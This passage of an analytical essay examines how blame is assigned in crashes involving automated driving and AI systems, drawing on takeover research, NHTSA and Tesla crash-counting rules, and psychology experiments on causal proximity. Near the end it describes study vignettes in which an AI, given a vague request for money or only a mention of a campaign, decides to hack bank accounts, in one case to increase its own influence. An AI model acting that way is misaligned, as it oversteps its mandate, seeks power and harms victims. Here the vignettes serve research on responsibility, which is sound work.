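The problem gets worse in difficult conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated. When a distracting task slows the average driver, it usually also makes drivers' times vary more, so the slowest drivers may be delayed much more than the average driver.

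The average driver is an uncertain standard for blame. If a driver needed six seconds to respond and had four, showing that most people would have managed in four does not show that this driver could have. The driver may have been looking at a phone, which would be a fault, or may have been careful but slow to react.

### What one second is worth at motorway speed

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 36 metres every second. During an average takeover of 2.72 seconds it covers

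36.1 × 2.72 ≈ 98 metres

before the driver does anything at all. If the driver then brakes hard, losing 8 metres per second of speed every second, the car needs another 81 or 82 metres to stop. The total is about 180 metres. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, the average driver would need the warning about five seconds before the car would otherwise hit it.

With a one-second warning, the obstacle is 36 metres away when the alarm sounds. The average driver would hit it at full speed, 1.7 seconds before he or she would have responded. Even an impossibly fast driver who braked the instant the alarm sounded would hit it at about 97 kilometres per hour. Steering might help if the next lane were empty, but the driver would have to know that already, because there would be no time to look.

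As in Tempe, though, a driver may still be at fault for the seconds before the warning. In NHTSA's 16 crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact on average. But drivers are supposed to be watching the road throughout at Level 2, so the time they have to react starts when the hazard comes into view. Where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 289 metres in that time, enough for an attentive driver to stop with over a hundred metres to spare.

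NHTSA later measured how long the hazard was visible in a larger set of crashes from the same investigation. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 54 per cent of 109 crashes, and for less than 2 seconds in only 7 per cent. In a partly separate count of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of the drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash. Most of these drivers had a real opportunity to act before the system disengaged. At Level 3, where the driver may stop watching, the same 8 seconds would count for much less, because the driver would have no duty to notice the hazard without a request to take over.

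### What long supervision does to the operator

Earlier research on industrial automation offers an explanation for why so many people with their hands on the wheel did nothing. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when conditions become abnormal, which is usually when the job is hardest.

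Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The complacency that investigators later found in Tempe is consistent with those studies.

Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time manual control is needed. The first people to supervise automation had learned the job by hand, but she warned that later generations would lack those skills. She also thought abnormal conditions called for more skill than usual.

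The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process before taking charge of it, whereas a driver who has been reading has only a few seconds to do the same when control comes back.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, but there is later evidence that the problems persist despite better technology. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. The review does not show how many seconds people lose because of them. Takeover experiments cannot easily supply that figure, since an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot measure the skill a driver loses over five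 years.

Lost attention and lost skill affect blame differently. Drivers can do something about their attention on the day, at least by leaving the phone alone, but they cannot recover lost skill in the middle of an emergency. If anyone is at fault for the lost skill, it is probably someone who could have arranged practice months or years earlier, such as an employer or the operator.

### How a time window decides who was driving

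To classify a crash as automated or manual, regulators and manufacturers look at whether the person or the system had control during a period before the impact. If they looked only at the moment of impact, a crash would count as manual even when the system had given up control half a second earlier. The length of the period they choose affects the classification.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires manufacturers to report a serious crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form for now, and it plans a formal rule to make the order permanent.

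The agency wants to find defects, so it has good reason to collect reports broadly. It counts a system as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and it failed to activate. A driver who crashed twenty seconds after a failed attempt therefore appears in the same data as one whose car was steering itself when it hit a wall. The car could also have travelled over a kilometre in 30 seconds, with a fully alert driver in control for most of that distance. A report under the order shows only that a crash may deserve a closer look, and NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism.

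The order also leaves out near misses and, for Level 2 systems, crashes with only minor damage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, considers current data collection too weak for ongoing safety monitoring.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence supporting its request for European approval, reports collision rates for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system than Autopilot. Tesla counts a crash as having happened with the system engaged if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before. The company explains that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control, and that the rule also covers cases in which the system aborts shortly before impact.

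The table applies both rules to a serious crash in which the driver has the wheel at the moment of impact.

| Time from end of automation to impact | Tesla's collision rate | NHTSA's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Counts as automated | Reportable |
| 4 seconds | Counts as automated | Reportable |
| 12 seconds | Does not count as automated | Reportable |
| 40 seconds | Does not count as automated | Not reportable |

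The third row is the contested one. Koopman (2025) objected in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and that a longer window would probably reveal more crashes to which the system contributed. The research on takeovers partly supports him. Five seconds is comfortably longer than the average response, but many slow drivers need longer, and it leaves little time for the driver to stabilise the car.

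Tesla counted 142 major collisions on North American highways with the system engaged in the first ten months of 2025, and reported a rate 45 per cent below that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. If the longer window added 14 crashes, the rate would rise by about a tenth. Removing the advantage would take over a hundred more crashes, which seems a lot for the window alone to add. But Koopman has other objections to the comparison, including that people probably use the system on easier roads. He also says Tesla redacts the data outsiders would need to check it.

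A time window can also start with a warning. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* raised their maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour in January 2023. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, which is a request to take back control, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop safely. The system must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the demand begins before it starts this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, in which case it can start at once.

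At 130 kilometres per hour, a ten-second warning gives the driver 361 metres to work through the steps of a takeover while the car keeps itself in its lane. This is far better than a one-second warning, but it depends on the system detecting that the driver needs to take over. If the system fails to detect an obstacle, it may give no warning at all. A driver who grabs the wheel two seconds after a takeover demand can also end the automation before understanding the situation, and so loses the rest of the time that the regulation was meant to provide.

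### Does Autopilot let go in order to shift the blame?

NHTSA's finding about the last second encouraged suspicion that Autopilot switches itself off just before a crash so that Tesla can say the driver was in control. The technology site Futurism wrote that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, often circulated and that supposedly cleared Autopilot.

The finding does show that Autopilot often stopped controlling the car too late for the driver to do anything useful, but NHTSA gave no reason for the aborts. Some possible reasons are innocent. The software may have encountered a situation it could not handle, or automatic emergency braking, which intervened in about half of the crashes, may have taken over. A driver can also end the automation by turning the wheel at the last moment, as happened in Tempe.

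Tesla's counting rule is also evidence against the accusation. Tesla had already stated in its 2020 Impact Report that it counted crashes in which Autopilot was deactivated up to five seconds before impact. So an abort in the last second would not keep a crash out of Tesla's own statistics, and the crash would also fall within NHTSA's longer window.

Tesla would not need the abort to hold the driver responsible either. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) says the driver is in control at all times, whether or not the steering feature is on. On that view, if Autopilot is steering a car into a fire engine, the driver is already in control, and Autopilot's disengaging does not change that.

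The claim about design is therefore unproven, and the counting rules make it less likely. Proving it would require evidence of why the software aborts, such as engineering records. The aborts can still mislead people, whatever their purpose. A company's rules for its statistics do not apply to what it tells a newspaper about a particular crash, so it could truthfully say "Autopilot was off at the moment of impact" when the driver had been in control for only the last 18 metres.

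## Why do people blame whoever was closest to the harm?

Saying "Autopilot was off at the moment of impact" helps a company only if people care who was closest to the crash in time. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have studied whether they do, mostly by giving people a short story about a mishap and asking how much each character caused it or deserves blame. These stories usually involve only people and ordinary events, so the studies show how closeness affects judgement when no machine is involved.

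According to Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, the early work on closeness dates from a time when psychologists thought of the ordinary person as an "intuitive lawyer", who asks whether someone's part in a harmful event deserves a penalty. Johnson and Drobny's 1985 work on civil liability belongs to this period. Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea (2015) report in *Reversal of Fortune* that the early experiments showed a "causal proximity bias", in which people blamed a negligent defendant more when fewer steps lay between the negligent act and the harm. In later experiments the bias has looked smaller and less consistent, and in some it was reversed.

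### The last person to act

Suppose John and Michael each draw a card, and win a prize if the colours match. John draws red and then Michael draws black. In experiments, people asked how the pair might have won tend to say that Michael could have drawn red too, although John could equally well have drawn black. They also expect Michael to feel guiltier than John, and John to blame Michael. Michael had no more control over his card than John had over his, so the only difference between them is that Michael went second.

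The same pattern appears when people choose how to act. In one experiment, participants played students who read an article and guessed which questions a teacher would ask about it. When they guessed wrong, they were more critical of the teacher if the questions had been written after they guessed rather than before. In a follow-up, participants played the teacher, and they chose easier questions if the student had already finished studying. The experimenters thought that participants were more afraid of blame when they acted last. However, a teacher who writes a test after the students have studied might seem better able to allow for what they studied, so this result could reflect a belief about control as well as order.

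In an online experiment with 2,022 participants, the two people were more alike. Each participant read one of 18 versions of a story about Alice and Zoe, who work for the same company and sometimes log in to its central computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address if two people are logged in at once. When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same time, 81.5 per cent of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in after the other, only 39.5 per cent said so, and 43.9 per cent named only the woman who logged in later. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which extends this kind of research to chains that include an AI, cites the result among several in which people generally saw the event closer to the outcome as more of a cause.

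Those percentages are for judgements of causation. Other participants rated how much blame or praise each woman deserved. When neither had broken a rule, the ratings stayed close to neutral, even in versions where the computer deleted important customer information. Going last can therefore make someone look like the cause without making people blame them. Many of the experiments on order measured only judgements of cause, so their results may not apply to blame.

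### Breaking a rule matters more than going last

In some versions of the story, company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon, so that one of them was always free to answer the telephone. Zoe broke this policy by logging in during the morning. When the two logged in together, 80.4 per cent of participants named Zoe as the sole cause. When Zoe logged in first and Alice second, 62.7 per cent still named Zoe alone, and only 14.7 per cent named Alice alone. The order seems to have had some effect, but the broken rule had a much larger one. Participants also blamed Zoe heavily, rating her −2 on average, where −3 meant "very blameworthy".

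This is odd, because the policy was about telephones and had nothing to do with the fault in the computer. Participants may have blamed Zoe first and then seen her as a cause. According to Alicke and colleagues, people blame someone more if they think that person caused the harm, but also see someone as more of a cause if they already blame that person. Participants may also have assumed that Zoe rarely broke the policy, which would make her logging in that morning the unusual event that might explain the unusual email.

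Either way, the finding is a reason for caution when blaming operators. Investigators can often find some rule that an operator broke, and the operator is often also the last person to have acted. In Tempe, the rule against phones was closely connected to the crash, but people might react in a similar way to a broken rule that made no difference.

### When people look further back

People prefer voluntary human acts to physical events as explanations, so they do not always stop at the nearest cause of a harm. Suppose someone throws a lighted cigarette into a shrub and the wind fans the flames. The wind is closer to the damage, but people are more likely to name the smoker as the cause. If a second person pours petrol on the fire, people are more likely to name that person. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, take this example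 from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and report that later experiments support them.

Blame also depends on what the person intended and could foresee. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate how much the key events in a sequence caused a bad outcome and how much blame they deserved. The researchers varied an event's place in the sequence, whether it was intentional and whether its result was foreseeable. People tended to rate later events as stronger causes. But they also rated intentional acts and acts with foreseeable results higher on both cause and blame than unintentional acts or physical events.

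In some sequences people favour the earliest cause, a tendency known as the causal primacy effect. If someone pushes the first of ten dominoes, the ninth is the closest cause of the tenth's fall, but hardly anyone would pick it as the explanation. When each event brings about the next, people tend to imagine undoing the event that started the chain.

*Crediting Causality* offers a single rule for the card game and the dominoes, which seem to call for opposite rules. In four experiments, college students gave each event credit according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. In the card game, the chance of losing is one half before anyone draws and still one half after John draws red, since Michael may draw either colour.

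| Event | Chance of losing before it | Chance of losing after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| John draws red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Michael draws black | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

John's draw did not change the chance of losing, so Michael gets all the credit for the loss. With the dominoes, the last tile is very unlikely to fall before the push and almost certain to fall after it, so the later tiles add very little to that chance. The rule therefore gives the most credit to the last event when the events are independent and to the first event when each leads to the next.

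We can apply this rule to Ana, whose car swerved 8 seconds after she engaged a system with a faulty update. The engineers did not cause her to press the button, so the two acts are independent, like the two draws. With the faulty update already in the car and the road markings ahead, pressing the button raised the chance of a swerve from zero to nearly one. Ana gets most of the credit because she acted after the engineers. If the update had reached the car while the system was already driving, the engineers would get most of the credit instead, even though nobody would have behaved any better or worse.

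But Ben's handoff also raised the chance of a swerve from zero to nearly one, and the three hours that followed don't change that calculation. So although the rule can explain why people might see a driver as more of a cause than the engineers, it can't explain why they would judge Ana more harshly than Ben.

The distinction between causing a harm and enabling it could even favour both drivers. In three experiments, *Causes, Enablers and the Law* found that participants thought someone who brought about a harm was more responsible, and deserved a longer prison sentence and a higher fine, than someone who only made it possible. Ana's handoff arguably made the swerve possible, while the faulty code brought it about. If people describe her handoff that way, she was only an enabler, even though she was the person closest in time to the harm.

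How a story is told can also matter. *Crediting Causality* found that people's judgements depended partly on the order in which they learned about events. In *The blame game*, participants blamed the person whose act came first in the story more than the person whose act came last, whatever order the acts happened in. A newspaper account that opens with Ana pressing the button might therefore increase the blame she gets before readers have thought about closeness.

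### Giving an order and carrying it out

In many real cases, an earlier person tells a later one what to do. Cheung and colleagues studied this with stories based on real crimes. In the main one, a man instructs another man to attack a woman, and she dies of her injuries. On average, ninety British participants assigned 58.4 per cent of the causation and 54.2 per cent of the blame for her death to the attacker, and the rest to the man who had instructed him.

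Those percentages show how blame was divided between the two men, but participants blamed both heavily when they could choose any numbers they liked. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives average blame ratings of 91 out of 100 for the attacker, who was closer to the harm, and 83 for the instigator.

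This does not show that closeness made the difference, because the attacker also did the physical harm. In a second experiment, with 256 participants, the researchers therefore moved both men further from the outcome. In one version of the main story, the woman survives the attack with a damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall down a flight of stairs. Participants rated both men in this version as slightly less of a cause and slightly less deserving of punishment. Closeness accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in each of these ratings, once other factors were set aside. It had no significant effect on blame (p = .238), although the paper's abstract lists blame among the judgements that fell.

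The experiment also used two new stories with the same structure. Across all three, participants on average still rated the person who carried out the instruction more harshly than the instigator when another event came between that person's act and the final harm. But that difference came from the new stories. In the story with the fall on the stairs, participants judged that the two men contributed equally to the death and deserved equal punishment, as they had in the 2024 report. The researchers note that the attacker in that story was hired, while in the new ones he was a friend or acquaintance who agreed without any clear incentive, which may have made him seem a worse person. They also warn that the experiment was too small to compare the stories reliably.

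Intention mattered more than closeness. In a third experiment, with 136 participants, people blamed the two men almost equally (91.9 and 92.3) when the instigator had wanted the woman dead. When he had only wanted the attacker to "rough up" the woman, they blamed him less (85.2) than the attacker (94.0). A fourth experiment, with 384 participants, varied both intention and closeness. Closeness no longer significantly affected judgments of cause, blame or punishment, only how foreseeable people thought the death was. Perhaps people use closeness to infer what someone intended, and need it less once they know.

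Accidents inside companies are more like the Tempe case, where managers had decided months earlier how the test drivers would work. Chomos (2018, *Hierarchical causal chaining*) asked 528 online participants about wrongdoing involving a top manager and a middle manager, and varied what each could foresee and whether each had a choice. Participants tended to hold the person closest to the wrongdoing most culpable, but choice and foreseeability were the main influences on their judgements. The pattern also depended on participants' attitudes, such as those towards big business.

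### Extra steps can reduce blame or add to it

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports the most direct test of distance in causal steps, with three experiments and 1,302 participants. The researchers varied how many links separated an action from a harm and how reliably each link led to the next. People judged more leniently when the chain was longer or its links were weaker. But the effects were small once the researchers controlled for factors that earlier experiments had mixed up with distance. Knowing whether the action was connected to the harm at all made a much bigger difference.

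*The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (Engelmann, 2022) explains why people judge someone less severely for causing harm through a chain of events than for causing it directly. People see a chain as a weaker connection, so they think the person was less able to foresee the harm.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can be reasonable. If an act leads directly to harm 80 per cent of the time, the person has good reason to expect harm. If it has to pass through three links that each work 80 per cent of the time, the chance is

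0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

and the person has less reason to expect it. With links that work 99 per cent of the time, three of them still give a chance of 97 per cent, so the length of the chain hardly matters. Faulty software may pass through many steps between an engineer's desk and a car, but most of those steps are very reliable. Counting them is a poor way to judge what the engineer could foresee.

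Frenga and colleagues found that extra steps can also increase blame. In three experiments with 338 participants, they tested the idea that each step between a negligent act and the harm may be another chance for the defendant to prevent it. For example, someone who carelessly leaves a pan on a lit stove seems much worse if they then smell smoke, go out anyway and ignore a neighbour's call, even though more steps now separate the first mistake from the fire. The researchers easily reversed the proximity bias, but found the original effect "surprisingly difficult" to reproduce.

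These results need not contradict each other. An extra step outside the person's control makes the harm harder to foresee, while a step at which the person could have acted is a missed chance to prevent it. The number of steps is the same in both cases, so people must be responding to something other than the number.

On this account, people might even blame Ben more than Ana, since he had three hours to switch the system off and she had 8 seconds. In the example, neither had any reason to do so, but someone who read only that Ben had left the system on for three hours might well assume he had missed a sign of trouble.

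Distance in space seems to work in a similar way. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments on whether people feel more obliged to help a stranger who is nearby. Someone close to a victim usually has more direct information, is more likely to belong to the same group and can help more effectively. Once the researchers separated these factors from distance, distance alone made no difference. They studied the duty to help, not blame for causing harm, but Waymo's remote assistants raise much the same issue of whether someone far away can see and do enough.

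### Why does closeness have any effect?

One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine the last event turning out differently. *Counterfactual thinking and recency effects in causal judgment* (2021) gives the example of a basketball game, where people are more inclined to say that the last basket won the game than that the first one did. If they imagine the last shot missing, the team does not win, so that basket looks decisive. The explanation also fits the finding that people favor the earlier event when either of two events would have been enough on its own. In that case, taking away the later event changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant.

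The researchers also tested this explanation by asking participants to imagine one of the events turning out differently. The effect of order got weaker when participants imagined a different outcome for the earlier event, and stronger when they did so for the later one. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing what people imagine can change whom or what they see as the cause. Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, found that the association also works in reverse. Participants who learned that a character had been thinking about how things might have gone differently inferred that the event was more recent and more controllable.

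Imagining an event undone cannot explain everything, though. *Crediting Causality* ruled it out as the main explanation of its results and favoured one based on changes in probability, although what people can easily imagine may affect how probable they think an outcome was. The fourth experiment by Cheung and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Participants thought there was a 14.8 per cent chance that the death would still have happened without the instigator, and a 22.6 per cent chance without the attacker. They saw the instigator as harder to replace, yet rated the attacker as more of a cause and more blameworthy. The researchers suggest that the attacker's physical contact with the victim may explain this.

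People may also blame whoever was closest to the harm because they think that person could foresee it better. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* identified foresight as the crucial link between closeness and leniency, and foreseeability was the only rating that closeness still affected in Cheung and colleagues' fourth experiment. Lagnado and Channon, and also Chomos, varied foreseeability directly and found that it changed judgements of blame or culpability. This is good evidence that foresight affects blame. The evidence that closeness affects blame through foresight is a little weaker, because deciding to blame someone may have led participants to rate the outcome as more foreseeable.

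Neither Alice nor Zoe could have known about the fault, so foresight doesn't explain why people picked the later of the two as the cause. But people hardly blamed either woman unless she had broken a rule. This suggests that order can affect judgements of cause without any belief about foresight, but that people usually blame someone only if they believe the person could have foreseen the harm or did something wrong. The card game fits this pattern less well, because people expected John to blame Michael for a random draw. They may have been predicting how John would feel rather than judging what Michael deserved.

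Closeness affects people's judgements, but often because they infer foresight and control from it. If we know only when each person acted, we may reasonably guess that someone who acted a few seconds before a crash could see more of the danger than someone who acted the previous year. That guess is less useful once we know what each person could see and do. Ana and Ben had the same information and no chance to correct the swerve, so we can't infer anything more about Ana's foresight or control from the 8 seconds.

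Most of these experiments do not test that comparison, because they vary the order of events or the number of steps and often change the time as well. A survey of what people think also cannot establish what they ought to think. Whether blaming the nearest person is an error depends on whether that person had the foresight and control that others infer, and on whether closeness could justify some blame even without foresight or control.

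## Do people blame the human more when the other party is a machine?

Most experiments on closeness put a person at each end of the chain. When a machine replaces one of them, the results conflict. In some experiments participants put nearly all of the blame on the human, and in others they put most of it on the machine.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things. One question is whether people blame the human more than the machine for the same accident. Another is whether they blame the human more than they would if the machine were another person. A driver who shared control with a machine might get most of the blame for a crash, but people might blame a driver who had taken over from a colleague just as much.

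### Drivers who have just taken back control

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked thirty Americans eligible for jury service to read sixteen short accident reports. In each report, an AI driving a car tells the human to take over, and the car crashes while the human is driving. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), where 50 meant equal fault. The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged more than 27.

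Participants may have thought it silly to fault software but been willing to fault the people behind it. Two more groups of thirty therefore rated the same reports with a different label at the top of the scale, either the developers of the AI or the company that created it. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. A further group of 35 read one report each and answered separate questions about fault, cause, blame and legal liability. Their answers on the main questions averaged between 23 and 29, and the choice of word made no significant difference.

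Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for this pattern, in which the person who receives control gets most of the blame even when the handoff left them badly placed to do well. But we can't call a judgement biased without some idea of the right answer, and the reports hardly supply one. None of them describes a driving error by the AI. It runs into congestion or heavy rain and requests help, as designed, and then a person who has been driving for anything from a few moments to an hour has a collision. Several collisions are minor bumps at a red light, and blaming the driver for those seems a reasonable guess. Research on takeovers gives good reason to excuse a driver in the first seconds after a handoff, but much less reason to excuse one who has been driving for half an hour.

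The scale also makes the verdict look harsher than it was, because a scale with one party at each end shows which party people blame more, but not how much they blame either. The group of 35 separately rated whether each party had behaved in a morally wrong way, with 0 for "definitely not" and 50 for "unsure". The driver averaged 42 and the AI 25. So on average these participants leaned slightly towards thinking the driver had done nothing morally wrong, although their average rating of who deserved the blame was 23, well towards the driver's end.

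### Does it matter how recent the handoff was?

The sixteen reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long after the handoff the crash happened. The crash came within moments or about a minute in half of the reports, and between ten minutes and an hour later in the rest. Avery doesn't report testing whether the delay changed the answers, but the article's appendix gives the average score for each report, and grouping those averages shows a pattern.

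| Reason for the handoff | Crash soon after the handoff | Crash 10 to 60 minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Light congestion | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Heavy rain | 20.1 | 8.8 |

Higher numbers mean less fault for the driver. The average across all the reports was 16.5 when the crash came soon after the handoff and 8.5 when it came later. The reports form eight pairs meant to differ only in this timing, and the number was higher for the earlier crash in all eight. The same was true in all eight pairs for the group that rated the developers (20.3 against 4.6) and the group that rated the company (21.6 against 9.1).

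Participants were therefore slightly more lenient to drivers who had only just taken over. The obvious explanation is that a driver who has been in control for a minute has had little chance to assess the situation. But the AI's last act was also closer to the crash in those reports, so closeness might have counted against the AI. The scores for rain favour the first explanation a little. Rain made a clear difference when the handoff was recent and almost none when it was not, which makes sense if participants were considering how hard it is to take over in a storm, but closeness alone would not explain why the weather mattered.

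This is suggestive evidence at best, because the groups were small and the paired reports differ slightly. In one pair, the later crash happens while the driver is changing lanes, which suggests a driving mistake, but the report of the earlier crash gives no such detail. The effect was also modest. Even in the report most favorable to the driver, in which a rainstorm ends hours of automated driving and the crash follows moments later, the average was 27 against the AI and 36 against its developers.

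Participants showed no sympathy for drivers' lack of practice. The average was 11.8 when the AI handed back control less than once a month and 12.6 when it did so a couple of times on a typical trip. Fading skill is one of the main reasons takeovers go badly, but participants either didn't know this or didn't consider it an excuse.

This is the only study discussed here that varies time itself, and it does so only after control returns to the human. Ana and Ben handed control over and had no chance to take it back. A short interval means that Ana's own choice was recent, but for Avery's drivers it means that the machine's was. We therefore can't use these scores to predict whether people would blame Ana more than Ben. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same story, with an interval of 8 seconds for one group and 3 hours for the other.

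### Replacing the machine with a person

The accident reports also can't show whether people judge drivers more harshly because their partner is a machine, since no version has a human partner. Avery made that comparison in a different setting, with 130 participants who read about a young Black man charged with assault. An adviser recommended bail of $40,000, when about $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Researchers later concluded that racial bias may have affected the decision. Half of the participants read that the adviser was an AI, and the other half read that it was a human expert with the same record of good advice.

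The average blame rating, on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. The judge got a somewhat larger share of the blame for trusting a machine than for trusting a colleague. The difference is statistically significant (p = .02), but much smaller than we might expect from the driving scores. The story also only loosely fits the idea of a handoff, because the judge received only advice and kept the final decision throughout.

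*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Nothing in the story indicated which of them had made the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two.

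In all four experiments, participants gave the human a larger share of the blame when the partner was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points. In the second experiment, for example, they gave the human about 65 out of 100 for an error made alongside an AI, and between 51 and 54 for the same error made alongside a colleague. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely mixed up file numbers.

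People also blamed themselves more when their partner was an AI. In the first experiment, participants imagined being the human in the team. Those with an AI partner gave themselves 47.8 on average, and those with a human partner gave themselves 40.8. Even the higher average is below half, so participants did not readily take the blame, but they were less willing to pass it to an AI than to a colleague.

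#### Why the machine gets less

The two sets of studies explain the difference differently. Avery thinks that people see machines as lacking moral capacity, so they assign the fault to the nearest human who has it. Participants in the bail study rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault where they gave higher ratings. The link was weak, though, and may reflect little more than people giving the AI low ratings for both moral capacity and fault.

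Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect is explained by autonomy, meaning how free each member of the team seems to act on its own judgement. Participants saw the human as more autonomous than the AI, and this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second experiment. The fourth experiment found no support for the idea that people were responding to whether the AI has a mind. However, participants in the second experiment rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have decided whom to hold responsible and then described that person as freer.

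A slider also doesn't show which of the two judgements has changed. Every point that participants take off the AI has to go to the human, so the human's share can rise even if participants think no worse of the human. To tell which one changed, we need participants to rate the human and the AI on separate scales.

#### The same part, played by a person or an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100. All five experiments involve a man called Henry Brown and an AI in the theft of millions of dollars from hacked bank accounts. In most versions, Brown gives the AI a task and the AI hacks the accounts. In the third experiment, the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking. The table compares the average blame for each role.

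| Part in the theft | Played by the human | Played by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks because of that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Hears that request and decides to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human gets more blame than the AI in every row, by 20 to 40 points. This is clear evidence that people blame a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. It is weaker evidence that having a machine partner increases the blame a human gets, because no version of the story has two people in it.

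The closest comparison is Cheung and colleagues' story of a man who told another to attack a woman, in which the instigator received 83 for blame and the attacker 91. When Brown ordered an AI to hack a bank, he received 87 and the AI 47. The crimes are too different for the exact numbers to mean much, but the person who gave the order seems to have received about as much blame with a machine accomplice as with a human one, while the machine received far less than the human accomplice did. If so, people who can give any ratings they like assign less blame in total when the accomplice is a machine, while people who have to divide a fixed total give the blame the machine doesn't get to the human.

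### When the machine decides how to do the job

The AI acts last in the hacking story, except in the experiment that swapped the roles, so a preference for blaming whoever was nearest to the harm should increase the blame it receives. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants rated the AI higher than Brown both as a cause of the losses (80 versus 42) and for blame (78 versus 45).

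The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown explicitly told it to break into the accounts, the ratings reversed. Participants rated Brown 82 as a cause and the AI 62, and the gap in blame was wider, at 87 to 47. The versions differed in who chose to commit a crime, but the order of events was the same and the AI was equally close to the theft. Their positions in the chain therefore can't explain why people blamed the AI more in one version and Brown more in the other.

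The reasons that participants wrote down in the first experiment also count against closeness in time as the explanation. Of these, 26 per cent referred to intention or to what someone could foresee, 20 per cent to autonomy and 18 per cent to rule-breaking. The researchers had suggested that the AI might receive more blame because it was nearer in time to the harm, but they thought these answers supported the other explanations better.

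These results look like the opposite of Avery's, and the direction of the handoff explains part of the difference. A driver who has taken back control is driving when the car crashes, while a user who has handed over a task may be doing nothing when the harm occurs. In both cases, people mostly blamed whoever was acting at the time, unless that party was a machine following orders. But the AI also does different things in the two stories, asking for help in the rain in one and robbing a bank in the other. Nobody has compared the two directions with the same machine making the same mistake, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to direction alone.

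One result in the hacking story is harder to explain. In a third version, Brown tells the AI that he has some promising political projects and wants to raise money for a campaign, but he doesn't ask it for anything. The AI decides that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank. Participants still rated Brown's blame at 49, compared with 50 when he had asked for money. Perhaps some of them suspected that he knew what he was doing, or used the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Even so, that is a lot of blame for someone who only mentioned a campaign. Of all these results, this one comes closest to Elish's moral crumple zone, because Brown had no control over what the AI did and had delegated nothing to it.

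### When the company can be blamed too

In many of these studies, participants can blame only the human or the machine. That leaves out the people who built the machine, who in real accidents may have made the most important decisions.

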